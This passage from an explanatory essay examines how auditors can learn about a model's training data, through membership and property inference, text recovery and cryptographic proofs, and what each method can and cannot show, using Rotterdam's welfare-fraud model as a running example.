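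Even a good test is unreliable when few of the candidates were training cases. Suppose it flags 10% of training cases and 1% of other cases. If half the candidates were training cases, 91% of the flagged cases would be training cases, but if only one in a hundred were, the share would fall to 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness partly for this reason, and recommends using it to rank cases by risk. LiRA is least suited to deciding whether one particular file was used, which is what the patient wants to know.

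Property inference estimates facts about the whole set of cases, such as what share of them were women. This is closer to what the auditors of the welfare models needed. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shares of different categories in fine-tuning data. Like SELECT, its method compares how examples would change the weights with how the weights actually changed, but it uses labeled examples from each category. In the more accurate version, the researchers also fine-tune many models on known mixtures and train a small network to convert the measurements into shares.

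On four text collections with 3 to 10 categories each, the method's average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 points for GPT-2. Assuming equal shares for all categories would have given an error of 15.4 points. The method needs the earlier version of the model and examples from the same source as the hidden data, so it can't be used on most closed files.

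Errors of that size would often be too large. People under 27 made up 0.4% of Rotterdam's training file, when a representative file would have had about 7%. An estimate typically off by 5 or 10 percentage points could easily have missed this gap, which made the model's treatment of young people so doubtful.

Counting how often something appears in a model's output is an even less reliable way to estimate how often it appeared in the training data. Another language model wrote the training documents for Brzozowski and colleagues' tests, and it repeatedly invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared in 25% of the documents about one subject and 25% of the texts recovered from the models trained on them. For another subject, the figures were 43% and 14%. For cake baking, they were 0.5% and 49%, a 98-fold overestimate.

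Reconstructing whole training examples is harder. Researchers have recreated some training images by adjusting a trial image in small steps until it fits an image network's weights. Morris and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for text because nobody can change a word by a small amount. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered facts word for word, but the documents had been written to teach those facts, so the results are poor evidence that an auditor could recover a medical record that appeared once.

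### The privacy problem

Anyone with the necessary access can use a recovery method. If an auditor can show that a record was in Rotterdam's file, so can a neighbor or an employer with the same access. Everyone in that file had been investigated for welfare fraud, so revealing that someone was in it would be damaging even without further detail. Morris and colleagues advise builders to be cautious about releasing weights, since it is still unknown how much can be learned from them about the training data.

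Recovery is also harder when the builder has trained the model well. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that standard techniques against overfitting greatly reduce LiRA's advantage without making the model less accurate. These techniques are worth using for their own sake, so an auditor can hardly ask a hospital to leave them out. A model that leaks a lot about individual patients is easier to audit this way, but it was probably trained badly.

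### Proving a fact without showing the cases

If the builder cooperates, an auditor can use cryptography to answer particular questions about the training records without opening them. The builder first publishes a fingerprint of the training file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing one digit in the file would change the fingerprint completely, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The builder includes a secret random number in the calculation so that nobody can identify the contents by fingerprinting guesses. Publishing the fingerprint commits the builder to that file, so if a court later orders the builder to produce it, the court can check that nobody has altered it.

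The builder can also fingerprint each record separately, then combine the fingerprints in pairs repeatedly until one is left. To prove that a particular record is in the file, the builder reveals that record and the fingerprints needed to recompute the final one from it. For a file the size of Rotterdam's, with 12,707 records, the proof needs at most 14 fingerprints. A claimant could get a firm answer about her own record without seeing anyone else's and without the false alarms of membership inference.

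A zero-knowledge proof goes further, by showing that a statement about the committed file is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose an auditor asks how many people in the file were under 27. The city writes a 1 beside each person under 27 and a 0 beside everyone else, and keeps a running total. The answer of 52 is correct if certain equations hold:

- each mark agrees with the date of birth in the committed record
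- each total equals the previous total plus the new mark
- the last total is 52

After the city commits to all these hidden values, the auditor chooses a random number for each equation. The city multiplies the error in each equation by its random number and must show that the results add up to zero. If even one equation is false, the sum will almost certainly not be zero, because the city didn't know the random numbers in advance and so couldn't arrange for the errors to cancel. Further cryptography lets the auditor check the sum without seeing the values.

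The auditor also needs to know that the city fitted its model to this file. This is fairly easy to prove for a logistic regression. The builder of the endocarditis score would only have to prove that predicted and recorded death totals match for each treatment and each age group, because no other weights in that formula would make them all match.

A neural network has no such shortcut, so the builder has to prove every step of the training. Because each multiplication adds to the proof, proving takes far more computation than training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) showed that such proofs were possible for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, though training a large language model involves vastly more arithmetic. The scheme keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the network's design, and the builder can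 then answer further questions about the data with further proofs.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that needs less computation than a full proof. The builder hands over the data and a record of the training run, including weights saved along the way, and the checker looks for inconsistencies. For example, a model briefly predicts data better just after training on it, so the saved weights should show this effect for the data the builder claims to have used at that point. Because the checker has to see the data, the method would suit a regulator with a legal right to the training cases better than a claimant without one.

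### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the question the auditor asked. An auditor who asked Rotterdam how many women were in the file would get a correct answer but might never learn about the 52 young people. Someone reading the file itself can notice a problem without having asked about it, as the reporters at Lighthouse Reports could.

The proof also shows only what the records contain, and the records may be false. A hospital could commit to a file that omits patients who died at home, then correctly prove that the recorded death rate among elderly farmers is low. If the builder invents a thousand records before publishing the fingerprint, later proofs will include them as if they were real. Requiring laboratories or clinics to sign records electronically when they create them would make records harder to invent, but a signed record can still contain a mistaken diagnosis.

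Proving facts about a file does not show how its cases were chosen, as the two invented cities with identical fraud files illustrate. Only City B had chosen people at random, but anything it could prove about its file would also be true of City A's, including that half the women investigated had committed fraud. Telling the cities apart would require a record of why officials chose each person, and someone would have to vouch for that record.

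Proofs can also leak private information if the auditor is allowed to ask enough questions. Suppose the city proves that its file contains 31 fraud cases among residents of one district, and then proves that it contains 30 when a certain woman is excluded. Neither proof alone identifies her, but the two together reveal that she is one of the fraud cases.
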